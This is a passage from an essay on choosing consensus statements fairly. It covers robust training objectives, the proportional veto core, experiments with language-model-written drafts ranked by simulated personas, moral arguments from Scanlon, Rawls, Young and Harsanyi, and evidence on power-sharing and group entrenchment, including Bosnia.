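Developers can use a similar objective in training, which matters because group DRO protects only labeled groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that group DRO may do no better than ordinary training for a group missing from the labels, and may even do worse.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed robust training for cases where nobody knows who belongs to which group, or even how many groups there are. They were worried about a feedback loop in which, for example, a speech recogniser that works badly for people with a minority accent drives some of them away, so the next version has less data from them and works even worse for them. In their simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training started out fair, but after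 500 rounds of retraining one group had almost no users left.

Their method needs only a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the population. It ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the rest by the square of their excess over it. They prove that the resulting quantity is an upper bound on the loss of any group of at least the assumed size, so training that lowers the quantity also lowers the bound. The average loss of the worst-served share is a tighter upper bound. In finance this average is called conditional value at risk. The lowest-share objective is the same measure with approval in place of loss.

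Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people. They trained ten autocomplete systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, half with ordinary training and half with their method. A thousand crowdworkers each used one of the systems to copy out ten tweets in one of the two dialects. The researchers used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would develop. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Results for the majority dialect fell slightly.

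This is encouraging, but the workers were assigned a dialect instead of using their own, and nobody ran the feedback loop with real users. Minority satisfaction was also higher than majority satisfaction, apparently because people particularly liked having slang completed for them. So the loss was again an imperfect measure of what people wanted.

In later work, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) gives examples in which shrinking the share moves the trained model from the best one on average to the best one for the worst-off subpopulation. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives a procedure that controls the worst case over all subpopulations of a given size, and reports good results for unseen subpopulations on tasks such as predicting wine quality. *Structure from Strategic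 Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) brings the measure to preference learning, where it can be applied across the people who judge a model's responses.

The main difficulty, which Hashimoto and colleagues raised themselves, is that bad data look just like a neglected minority. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 5,049 records from a dataset for predicting reoffending. Two methods that use no group labels, including Hashimoto and colleagues' 2018 method, did worse than ordinary training, even for the worst-off of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, both methods became accurate and stable. Flipping a fifth of the remaining outcome labels made both perform badly again.

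Zhai and colleagues therefore discard a small fraction of the highest losses at each step before focusing on the next highest. This improved results on three datasets, but a developer has to guess how much of the data is bad. The same remedy would be risky for consensus statements. In the 100-person example, suppose a designer discards the lowest few scores for each statement as probable errors and averages the next ten. Statement 2 still wins by 0.590 to 0.585 if the designer discards five scores, but statement 1 wins by 0.645 to 0.595 if the designer discards six, because most of M's low scores are then excluded.

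*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) instead infers the hidden groups first and then applies group DRO to them. It argues that less structured methods generally do worse when the aim is to help a specific set of groups. That is plausible, since a method that protects every possible coalition partly optimizes for coalitions that don't correspond to any real group. But inferring the groups brings back the problems of clustering.

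### Vetoes in proportion to size

The second rule uses only rankings, so nobody has to compare one person's approval with another's. It comes from work on voting by veto. In 1978, the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure in which each committee member makes one proposal, the status quo is added, and the members take turns striking out the option they like least until one remains.

Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to coalitions in 1981. As Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set it out, a coalition $T$ of $|T|$ people out of $n$, choosing among $m$ candidates, can veto

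$$v(T)=\left\lceil m\,\frac{|T|}{n}\right\rceil-1$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. The coalition blocks a candidate $c$ if there is a set $B$ of other candidates such that every member of $T$ prefers everything in $B$ to $c$, and $T$ has enough vetoes to eliminate everything outside $B$. The proportional veto core is the set of candidates that no coalition blocks.

With 10 people and 100 statements, one person has 9 vetoes and can block their 9 least liked statements. A group of three has 29 vetoes and can block any statement that all three rank below the same 71 others. The full group of ten has 99 vetoes and can block any statement if everyone prefers the same other statement to it.

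The members of a blocking coalition must all prefer the same alternative, which the least satisfied tenth need not do. Five people who find a statement too strict and five who find it too lenient will usually prefer different alternatives, so they can't block the statement together.

Ianovski and Kondratev illustrate the rule with 100 people choosing among three options. Sixty rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Majority rule picks *a*. But the 40 have one veto and can block *a*, and everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so only *b* is in the core. Ianovski and Kondratev remark that *a* might be the better choice if the options are candidates for president, but that it is unlikely to stop the violence if they are settlements to an armed conflict.

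Moulin proved that the core is never empty, but it can be very large. When 100 voters rank 100 candidates at random, it contains 73% of the candidates on average, so a designer needs a further rule to pick one. Ianovski and Kondratev propose "veto by consumption", in which all voters eat at the same speed, each starting with their least liked candidate. When a candidate has been fully eaten, its eaters move on to their least liked candidate still remaining. The last candidate left wins. The winner is always in the core, and no voter has the advantage of going first.

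Protecting every sizeable coalition can prevent a majority's favourite from winning. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, describe five voters and six candidates where three voters rank the same candidate first and the other two rank it last. The two can block it, and further vetoes eliminate all but one of the other candidates. The remaining candidate wins, although no voter ranks it in their top two.

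Very small minorities also get little protection. In a group of 100 choosing among 100 statements, M's six members have five vetoes, so they can block a statement only if all six rank it below the same 95 others. D has no veto. If the only candidates are statements 1 and 2, the 94 people who prefer statement 1 can block statement 2, but M can't block either one. M's protection depends on having many other statements that all its members prefer.

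The standard definition requires rankings, but Halpern et al. (2025) give a version for approval votes in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*. This version would suit platforms where people vote yes or no.

### Finding a statement in the core

A language model can write a practically endless supply of statements, so counting vetoed candidates no longer works. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a model given a particular prompt. Write $\mu(B)$ for the probability that a new draft falls in the set $B$. A coalition $T$ blocks a statement if all its members prefer everything in some set $B$ to that statement, and

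$$\mu(B)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon.$$

The margin $\epsilon$ makes blocking harder. Without it, every statement may be blocked, because for each one there may be another that everyone likes better. The smallest $\epsilon$ at which no coalition can block a statement measures how far that statement falls short of common ground. A shortfall of 0.1 means, for instance, that half the participants all prefer the same 60% of possible drafts to the statement.

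Their algorithm for finding a good statement is simple:

1. Draw a large number of drafts from the distribution.
2. Pick a participant at random and remove the remaining draft that this person likes least.
3. Repeat the second step until one draft is left.

Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of drafts and questions needed for a given $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on the number of participants. It grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts. About 30 drafts are enough to include at least one that meets this standard with the same confidence, and the rest of the effort goes into identifying it.

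No participant could pick out the worst of 10,800 statements. Participants could compare two at a time instead, but the simplest way of doing this would take about 58 million comparisons. In practice, a system would have to predict people's preferences, as the Habermas Machine does. The proofs assume correct answers, but prediction errors would affect who vetoes what.

### Experiments with simulated voters

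Fortunately, far fewer drafts were enough in the simulated-voter experiments mentioned earlier. Chooi and colleagues drew 100 personas at a time from a set of 815 simulated American adults, had GPT-5 mini write one statement for each, and then had it rank all 100 statements as each persona. The voting rules saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The table gives the average shortfall of each rule's winner, measured against the full 100 voters and 100 statements, for the three most polarising topics:

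| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda (best average rank) | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |

Veto by consumption always picks from the core of the sample it is given, so its success mainly shows that 20 voters and 20 statements represented the full set well. More surprisingly, plurality did worse than picking at random. Even when many people rank a statement first, many others may rank it near the bottom.

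The shortfalls may be small because the prompt asked every persona to look for common ground by writing a "bridging statement". A pool of blunter opinions would probably produce larger differences between the rules. The rules came out in the same order on real rankings, including some from the Habermas Machine experiments, with Borda the best of the standard rules and plurality the worst. But nobody asked people whether they thought statements in the core expressed common ground.

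Chooi and colleagues also had a GPT model write a consensus statement directly, and repeated the test with electorates made up only of conservative or only of progressive personas. For abortion, the average shortfalls were:

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters | Progressive voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
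| Model shown 20 statements and their rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Model given 20 voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |

The model's statements worked well for mixed and progressive electorates but badly for conservative ones, even when the model had the voters' rankings. The position it treated as a reasonable middle ground on abortion was probably closer to the progressive personas' views. A system that relies on a model to identify common ground could therefore fail a whole electorate, not just a minority.

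### The dispute over the Schulze method

The Schulze method can't give minorities the guarantee that the core does. It always elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first, if there is one, and Kondratev and Ianovski prove that any rule that does this will sometimes pick a candidate outside the core.

In the earlier example, a slight majority could choose an insult over 99 neutral statements under the Schulze method. The veto core lets any coalition of more than 1% of the participants block the insult, because 99% of the drafts are better for its members.

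But this protection depends on the model rarely writing the insult. If 40% of its drafts were insults, the insulted people could block them only if they made up more than 40% of the participants. When participants are evenly split between two statements, only the one that the model writes more often is in the core, apart from the margin $\epsilon$. The Schulze method is meant to prevent this frequency from affecting the outcome, although Chooi and colleagues reply that it reliably ignores extra copies of a statement only if they are exact.

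Whoever chooses the model and the prompt therefore has power over the result, much as whoever draws the groups does under the group rule. Chooi and colleagues say the distribution has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a politically moderate model, or drawing a participant at random and having the model write from that person's perspective, as in their experiments. The second option seems easier to defend because it gives every participant the same share of the drafts. But it still relies on the model to represent each person accurately, and a group with 6% of the participants would supply only about 6% of the drafts.

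## Moral reasons for counting individuals or groups

The rules described so far differ on whose low approval can keep a statement from being chosen. Data can show which statement each rule picks, but not whose dissatisfaction ought to matter. Designers tend to take their answer from moral philosophers, who were mostly writing about right conduct or the design of institutions, and whose arguments apply only partly to consensus statements.

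### Justifying a statement to each person

A strong case for counting individuals comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his formula, on which an act is wrong if it would break principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Applied to consensus statements, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A consensus statement goes out in the name of every participant, so the organisers owe each of them a justification.
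2. Only a person can accept or refuse a justification. A group has no point of view apart from those of its members.
3. One member's satisfaction is no answer to another member's objection.
4. The organisers should therefore compare objections one person at a time, and choose the statement whose strongest individual objection is weakest.

This counts against group averages, which can hide some members' objections behind other members' enthusiasm.

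Scanlon gives the example of Jones, a man suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a broadcast that a huge audience is enjoying. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, because no single viewer's disappointment comes close to Jones's pain and nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment.

In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) objects to what he calls the Individualist Restriction, which lets people reject a principle only because of what it would mean for a single person, so different people's objections cannot be added together. In rescue cases, the restriction may require giving everyone an equal chance of survival, even if fewer people survive as a result. It also means that six members of a small minority who share the same objection count for no more than one.

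Scanlon counts only objections based on reasons that anybody in the same situation would have, which rules out personal quirks. Even this very individualist theory therefore sorts people by their situation to some extent. Predicted approval scores aren't filtered this way, so a low score might reflect a serious grievance, a prejudice or a dislike of the wording.

### Low approval and lost approval

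The argument also leaves open how to measure the strength of an objection. The worst-off-individual objective depends only on how low a person's approval is. In *Should Losses Count*, Voorhoeve examines an interpretation of Scanlon called the Complaint Model, in which the strength of an objection also depends on how much the person loses compared with their best option.

In Voorhoeve's example, a council can either improve a park, which would help Bob, or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. Their levels of well-being would be:

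| | Improve the park | Remove the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 49 | 79 |
| Bob | 52 | 48 |

The park has the higher minimum, 49 to 48, although removing the wall would give Ann 30 more and Bob only 4 less. To give losses more weight when they fall on someone badly off, Voorhoeve takes the square root of each person's number under each option before subtracting. Ann's complaint against the park is then 1.9, and Bob's against removing the wall is 0.3. The model favours removing the wall because Ann's complaint is larger, without adding gains across people.

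Voorhoeve's measure of complaints can also reverse the minimum's choice between statements. In the 100-person example, the minimum selected statement 1 because the lone dissenter liked statement 2 even less than the six minority members liked statement 1. But on Voorhoeve's measure, the dissenter's complaint against statement 2 is only 0.16, while each minority member's complaint against statement 1 is 0.43. Someone who accepts that organisers owe each person a justification could therefore reasonably reject the worst-off-individual objective.

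Voorhoeve doesn't recommend the Complaint Model, though. He describes 900 patients spread around an island, all getting steadily sicker as they wait for treatment. By one route, the patients wait between 1 and 900 days. By the other, they wait between 2 and 901 days, so the wait at every place in the queue is a day longer. But the second route reaches one patient on day 2 instead of day 900, while each of the others waits only two days longer. Under the model, the second route is better because that one patient has by far the largest complaint against the first route.

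The same thing can happen with three participants and two statements:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First participant | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Second participant | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Third participant | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Statement 1 has higher lowest, middle and top scores than statement 2. The Complaint Model still picks statement 2, because the first participant would lose 0.45 under statement 1, whereas nobody would lose more than 0.30 under statement 2. Voorhoeve argues that adding complaints together either fails to solve this problem or turns the model into prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. The middle settings of the isoelastic formula express much the same view.

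There is also a practical difficulty, because each complaint depends on which other options are available. Removing one draft can therefore change the choice between two others. Voorhoeve considers this inconvenient but not irrational. It seems more serious for a system that chooses among machine-written drafts, because one extreme draft that a participant loves would strengthen that person's complaint against every other draft.

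### Representative persons in Rawls

Rawls did not apply the minimum to named individuals, though many authors attach his name to it. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains that the principle compares "representative persons" in different social positions, each with an expectation of how well life will go. He explicitly excludes the question of how to divide goods among people "identified by their proper names". A representative person's expectation is closer to a group average than to one participant's score.

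Rawls thought that a theory couldn't take every social position into account, because positions can be divided indefinitely, as farmers can be into dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on. He therefore picked out "starting places", the positions that shape people's prospects from birth. For most people, the two that matter are equal citizenship and their place in the distribution of income and wealth. Sex, race and culture also count where basic rights depend on them, because people can't change them. Positions that people enter voluntarily generally don't count, so workers can't veto free trade on the ground that it would damage their industry if it benefits the least advantaged.

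Rawls admits to "a certain arbitrariness" in defining the least advantaged. They might be everyone who earns about as much as an unskilled worker or less, or everyone who earns less than half the median. Such an income cut-off resembles the lowest-share objective, which averages over the bottom of a distribution, but it ranks people by what they have instead of by how much they like a statement.

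That difference matters more than the choice between individuals and groups. Rawls measures advantage in "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and deliberately ignores how satisfied people are with them. He doubts that people could agree on a public measure of satisfaction. His principles also apply to a society's basic institutions, and they put equal liberties ahead of economic gains.

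Calling the lowest individual approval score "Rawlsian" is therefore misleading, although the idea of judging an option from the position of the worst off comes from Rawls. The worst-off-group objective is somewhat closer to his view, provided the groups are starting places. Of the traits in the US guidelines project, gender and race fit this condition well, but party membership fits less well because it is voluntary.

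### What comparing groups reveals

Iris Marion Young's *Equality of Whom* (2001) gives a different reason to compare groups, arguing that comparing individuals misses structural injustice. Her *Social Difference as a Political Resource* explains structure with the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage. Someone who examined the cage one wire at a time would never understand why the bird couldn't fly away, because the bird is trapped by how the wires fit together.

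Young's main example, which she takes from Susan Okin, is the division of work between men and women. Families expect women to look after children, and good jobs require full-time availability. Women's jobs also tend to pay less, so a couple loses less income if the woman stays at home. She then depends on her partner's earnings and risks poverty if they separate. Each step alone could look like a personal choice or bad luck. The pattern appears only when someone compares women's position with men's. Because rules and habits produce this pattern, people can be asked to change it.

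Comparing individuals can miss an inequality. Two people may have the same income even though one had to overcome far greater obstacles to earn it, and Young doesn't regard them as equals in the relevant sense.

None of this requires groups to matter in their own right, since Young says that no group exists apart from its members. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern*, accepts that only individuals matter ultimately, but argues that relations between groups shape the lives of people whom nobody can yet identify, including people not yet born. An evaluation that covers only today's individuals would leave out those effects. Organisers therefore have a good reason to look at groups when a statement will become a principle for training a model. The participants are then partly a sample of later users in similar positions, and a group's average estimates how people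 in that position would respond.

But Young's argument supports the worst-off-group objective only indirectly. Structural injustice consists of constraints on people's lives, and approval scores don't measure those. If women give a statement low approval, that might lead an organiser to find such a constraint, but the low approval could also have another cause.

In *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, Young (2006) distinguishes people's interests and opinions from their "perspective", the experience and understanding that come with a social position. People who share a perspective can hold opposite opinions. She bases special political representation for disadvantaged groups on perspective because she doesn't want to attribute common opinions to all their members, which a group's average approval comes close to doing. Her argument makes a better case for having members of these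 groups write and criticise the drafts than for giving their average score special weight.

### Whether opinion groups qualify

Young's argument gives even less support to groups that an algorithm finds in people's votes. She distinguishes social groups from "aggregates", which outsiders assemble from people who share an attribute. Smokers are an aggregate when an insurance company groups them to calculate risks. A Polis cluster looks much like an aggregate, since its members may never have met, may not know they belong to it, and may end up in different clusters in the next conversation. According to a SuperSummary study guide, Young's 1990 book shows that she reserved special representation for oppressed or disadvantaged social groups and did not extend it to ideological ones.

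Some clusters may still correspond to a structural position. If most of the people who reject a housing statement are tenants with insecure leases, the cluster reflects a shared circumstance that Young would care about. An organiser couldn't tell this from the votes alone and would have to ask the members about their circumstances.

Lyon describes a society where people with surnames from A to M earn more than those from N to Z by coincidence, so a gap between two groups is not enough to show that social relations produced it. Opinion groups are less arbitrary than surname groups because they disagree about the question at hand. Organisers have a practical reason to use them, because a statement that one side of a divided public rejects won't work as common ground. This is a reason to seek acceptance from both sides, but it doesn't imply that either side has suffered an injustice.

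*Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* argues that Young's categories are arbitrary and inconsistent, and that they treat some groups as having a fixed essence. If so, a designer can't rely on her distinction to decide which groups belong in the partition. *Justice and the Politics of Identity* interprets her more sympathetically, as a theorist of structural positions rather than identities. On that interpretation, marginalised people gain more from attention to how their positions disadvantage them than from group-based representation.

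### Harsanyi's objection to absolute priority

Giving the worst off absolute priority may be a mistake, whether they are individuals or groups. Rawls argued for the difference principle by imagining people who choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it, and he thought they would guard against the worst outcome. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replies that nobody sensible chooses this way. Someone who did would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. Harsanyi thinks people should maximise expected utility instead, which favours the option with the highest average utility if they have an equal chance of being anybody.

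He objects on moral grounds that maximin gives unlimited weight to a small interest of the worst-off person. He imagines a very expensive treatment that would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, where paying for it would deny higher education to many others. Maximin requires the treatment, no matter how many people lose out or how much they lose.

The objection applies directly to statements. Suppose that 1,000 participants rate two of them:

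| | 999 participants | One participant |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Statement 2 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The worst-off-individual objective picks statement 2, so 999 people each lose 0.75 so that one person can gain 0.01. The worst-off-group objective would avoid this if that person were placed in a larger group. But if ten people shared the low scores and formed their own group, it would also pick statement 2, and the other 990 would each lose 0.75.

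Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for institutions and not for a doctor deciding how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He replied that a health service must also decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill, a choice that can affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asked what number of people could mark the point where one moral principle replaces another.

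Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't justify this line. Rawls's better reason is that institutions shape people's whole lives, so intuitions about sharing goods among known individuals may be a poor guide to designing them. But this reason doesn't support using the minimum to choose a statement for five people, since Rawls left out such small decisions. Choosing principles for a widely used AI system is more like designing an institution.

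Rawls also argued that sacrificing the worst off for a greater total violates Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi thinks this stretches the principle, because declining to give someone a resource is not using them. He adds that if ignoring someone's minor need did amount to using them as a means, ignoring another person's major need would be worse.

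A more promising reply is to keep the priority but limit it. With the isoelastic formula, statement 1 in the table ranks first at every degree of inequality aversion below about 18, so it is possible to favour dissenters strongly without accepting Harsanyi's extreme case. Statement 1 also ranks first under the Complaint Model. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* likewise finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but adds that a simple sum is only one of many functions that people might be morally required to maximise.

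Harsanyi accepted that maximin can be a useful approximation, partly because it requires less detailed comparisons of people's utilities. He expected it to agree with utilitarianism in most situations, but he thought maximin was always wrong when the two differed.

### Disapproval and disadvantage

Both egalitarian objectives give priority to whoever approves least, but disliking a statement is not the same as being badly off. The least satisfied participant may be a wealthy person with an extreme view. Suppose that tenants and landlords rate two statements about housing:

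| | Tenants | Landlords | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities should cap rent increases | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cities should balance everyone's interests | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If these are the groups, the worst-off-group objective picks the second statement and so protects the landlords, even if they are much richer than the tenants. The worst-off-individual objective also rejects the rent cap if even one landlord rates the statements this way. Grouping people by opinion would probably produce the same division. Grouping them by age or region would spread the landlords across groups, so their influence would depend more on their numbers. Grouping them by income would not solve the problem, because the worst-off-group objective protects the richest group as much as the poorest.

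A high score can also conceal disadvantage, because people who have learned to expect little may approve of a statement that offers them little.

Scanlon worried about this kind of measure early on. Darwall recounts in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that Scanlon's 1975 article "Preference and Urgency" defended an objective standard of well-being against subjective ones such as pleasure or preference satisfaction. Scanlon later came to doubt that he could rely so heavily on the concept of well-being, but he still assessed principles by their effects on important or urgent interests. Someone can strongly dislike a rent cap without having an urgent interest at stake.

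A designer could maximise approval among the least advantaged group alone. In the example, that would select the rent cap, which may well be the fairer policy. But landlords rate it at 0.20, so nobody could honestly call it a consensus.

Whether approval is the right measure depends on what the statement is for. If it will speak in the participants' names, approval is close to what matters, because a person's wealth doesn't make it acceptable to attribute to them a view they reject. If the statement will decide who gets housing, or how an AI system treats its users, people's circumstances matter as well. An organiser should then assess the statement's effects on people separately, because approval scores don't measure them, however the scores are combined.

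### Agreement as a goal

Some critics object to making agreement the target at all. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine's design "overemphasises the desirability of agreement", confines participation to a private, individual activity, and leaves people only to produce and rate opinions.

Young gives a reason to take the charge about agreement seriously. She reports a complaint from many social movements that appeals to a common good favour dominant groups. Poor people's demands for higher wages, for example, come to look like "special interests". In the housing example, likewise, the winning statement gains the landlords' approval by dropping what the tenants wanted. If the law currently suits the landlords, a vague agreement leaves them with everything they had. Both egalitarian objectives can therefore favour the status quo without anyone intending it.

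A reasonable reply is that a group sometimes needs a single text, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did when they addressed world leaders. Much of that text's force came from its support on every side. Refusing to aim for agreement would leave the choice between drafts to a majority or to whoever wrote them. Participants can also agree on a text and keep arguing about the rest.

This supports agreement as one possible result of a discussion, but not as the measure of its success. Organisers could partly address the critics' concerns by setting beforehand the minimum approval a statement needs from the least satisfied person or group. If no draft reaches it, they would publish the competing positions with the reasons for each. Palomo Hernández's complaint about private participation would remain, because changing the selection rule doesn't give participants a chance to talk to each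 other.

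## Whether fixed groups entrench the divisions they measure

Setting a minimum level of approval for every group, like using the group rule itself, requires a list of groups, and using the list may change the people it describes. A category becomes entrenched when its use in allocating influence makes it harder to change or leave. For consensus statements, this could happen in five steps:

1. Organisers fix a list of categories, such as party and religion, before anyone votes.
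2. The worst-off-group objective gives each category something close to a veto, because a statement can't score higher than its average approval in any category.
3. People who share an objection gain by presenting it as the objection of a listed category, and advocates gain by speaking for one.
4. Organisers collect later data by the same categories so that they can compare results, and therefore keep finding divisions along those lines and few others.
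5. People whose concerns don't match any category lose influence, including over which categories the next round uses.

The near-veto follows from arithmetic, as does some of the lost influence. In the 100-person example, the six members of M got the statement they could accept when they had their own group, but not when they shared one with bloc B. That difference rewards organising as a group, but it is a conjecture that people would respond to it. It is also a conjecture that organisers would keep old categories, although the temptation is understandable because surveys with different age bands, for example, are hard to compare. No published experiment seems to have selected statements repeatedly with the same groups and measured whether people became more attached to those groups.

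### Evidence from power-sharing governments

The best-studied analogue is power-sharing, which guarantees several ethnic or religious groups a place in government and often a veto. Arend Lijphart, the political scientist who did most to develop the theory, distinguished pre-determination, in which the law names the participating groups, from self-determination, in which the groups define themselves. Proportional representation, for example, allows self-determination because any large enough set of voters can win seats under whatever label it likes. Lijphart generally preferred self-determination because nobody has to decide which groups count or who belongs to them.

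Later authors call the two types corporate and liberal. Juon (2020), in *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity*, describes corporate power-sharing as quotas, vetoes and autonomous regions for specific ethnic groups. Liberal power-sharing protects any minority that is large enough, through federal structures, supermajority requirements and low electoral thresholds for joining a government. The group rule with demographic categories resembles the corporate type, while rules that protect every sizeable coalition are closer to the liberal type.

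Lijphart's critics object that guaranteed places give politicians little reason to seek support outside their own group. Horowitz (2014) contrasts Lijphart's approach with "centripetalism", which relies mainly on electoral incentives for moderates to compromise and form coalitions across ethnic lines. Centripetalism is closer to bridging than to a veto. But Horowitz notes that both approaches assume ethnic parties will represent the groups, so rewarding support from both sides doesn't in itself make the sides less important.

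*The long-term consequences of power-sharing for ethnic salience* (Juon, 2025) provides the most direct test of entrenchment, using surveys of more than 900,000 people in 132 countries. It finds that long periods of sharing power in practice reduce inequality between groups, which makes ethnicity matter less to how people identify themselves and intend to vote. It also finds that living for a long time under institutions that treat ethnic groups differently has the opposite effect on identity and voting intentions.

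Some comparisons are between members of the same group in the same year, so the result probably doesn't just reflect countries adopting these institutions where ethnicity already matters most. But these people will have lived under the institutions for different lengths of time mainly because they differ in age, and age could affect ethnic identity in other ways.

Stronger ethnic identities don't necessarily lead to more conflict. In the 2020 thesis, Juon found that corporate power-sharing reduced the risk of conflict for the groups it included and provoked backlashes from others, but found only limited support for the expectation that it would be destabilising in the long term. Liberal power-sharing had no strong effect on grievances or the risk of conflict, so avoiding named groups may also remove some of the reassurance that naming them provides.

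There is also evidence that people outside the categories lose influence. *Minorities overlooked* finds that the smallest ethnic groups can be more marginalised under ethnically based power-sharing than under institutions that don't mandate inclusion, but it doesn't find this problem under more liberal types of power-sharing. *The two faces of power-sharing* (2022) likewise concludes that power-sharing's benefits for democracy are partial and limited to the liberal type.

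### Three recognised peoples in Bosnia

Bosnia and Herzegovina shows how a list of groups can outlast its original purpose. The 1995 peace agreement included a constitution that recognises three "constituent peoples": Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs. Each has one member of the three-person presidency and five of the 15 seats in the House of Peoples, parliament's second chamber. If a majority of one people's delegates declare that a proposal threatens that people's vital interests, the proposal needs a majority in each of the three delegations to pass.

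Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for Bosnia's House of Peoples or its presidency because they didn't declare themselves members of a constituent people. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination, by 14 votes to 3 for the House of Peoples and 16 to 1 for the presidency.

The judges accepted that the rule was meant to restore peace, and that ending the war had required the three peoples' approval. But they pointed to progress since then, and to forms of power-sharing that don't completely exclude everyone else. They didn't require Bosnia to abandon power-sharing.

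Even members of the three recognized peoples could be ineligible. The Serb member of the presidency had to come from Republika Srpska, one of the country's two regions, and the Bosniac and Croat members from the other. A Bosniac living in Republika Srpska therefore couldn't stand either.

The government defended the system partly by citing the prominence of single-ethnicity parties. But reserving offices by ethnicity rewards such parties, so their success is a weak reason for keeping the rule. Changing the constitution also requires the consent of the House of Peoples, whose members all hold their seats because of the ethnic categories. The Office of the High Representative, which oversees the civilian side of the peace agreement, was still calling for change in a statement issued after the ruling, *Authorities must end shameful and severe violation of the principle of equality*.

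The Bosnian case is good evidence that a list of groups can exclude people and be hard to change, but weak evidence that such a list creates divisions, since Bosnia adopted its list after a war fought over the same divisions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

There is usually much less to fight over in a consensus statement than in a government. Politicians can build careers on reserved seats, but a participant in a two-week consultation gets no office, budget or party organisation. Juon's results concern people who lived under ethnically based institutions for long periods, and there is no reason to expect one round of voting to have a similar effect.

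In Bosnia, the veto belongs to a people's delegates, who decide what its vital interests are and can hold out for concessions. Under the group rule, a group's average comes from its members' own approval scores, so no leader can block a statement that most members like. The rule also always picks a statement, so a group can make one less likely to win but can't stop a decision from being made.

The comparison is more worrying when an organisation consults the same categories every year, especially if the statements become principles for a widely used AI model. Advocacy groups would then have a good reason to seek recognition, and those already on the list would have a reason to resist additions. Under the group rule, any new group could turn out to be the worst off and overrule the existing ones.

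Even in a single consultation, some people may not clearly belong to any group. The peacebuilding project used three groups: Jewish Israelis, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. A Druze citizen of Israel who doesn't identify as Palestinian would not fit neatly into any of them.

### Whether opinion groups escape the problem

Polis avoids much of this because it calculates new groups for each conversation. Nobody has to declare an identity, and no group is guaranteed a place in the next conversation. A group's members may also share nothing but a voting pattern, which would give them little to organise around. Connor (2026) reports in *Computing consensus* that a Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one experiment because its leader saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis identified as consensus. Such a lack of connection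 is a serious drawback for anyone interpreting the results, but it probably makes entrenchment less likely.

If party loyalty shapes people's answers on most topics, Polis may find roughly the same two groups each time it recalculates them. In that case the division comes from the participants, although repeatedly showing it to them might strengthen it.

Organisers can also turn opinion groups into fixed categories by carrying them from one conversation to the next. Suppose 100 people form two equal camps in a conversation about housing, and the organiser keeps those camps for a conversation about policing. Seventy people approve of a statement on policing and 30 reject it, 15 in each camp. Approval is 70% in both camps, so the statement looks like common ground. If the organiser clustered people again and the 30 formed their own group, the lowest approval rate in any group would be zero.

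Training can also preserve old groupings, though less visibly. The clusters MaxMin-RLHF finds keep influencing what the model writes until someone retrains it, even if people's disagreements have changed.

### Showing people their camps

Polis shows participants its opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project says the groups help them understand their own position relative to the group they align with, and see where people who think differently stand. This could help people understand each other, but they could also infer from it what someone like them is supposed to think.

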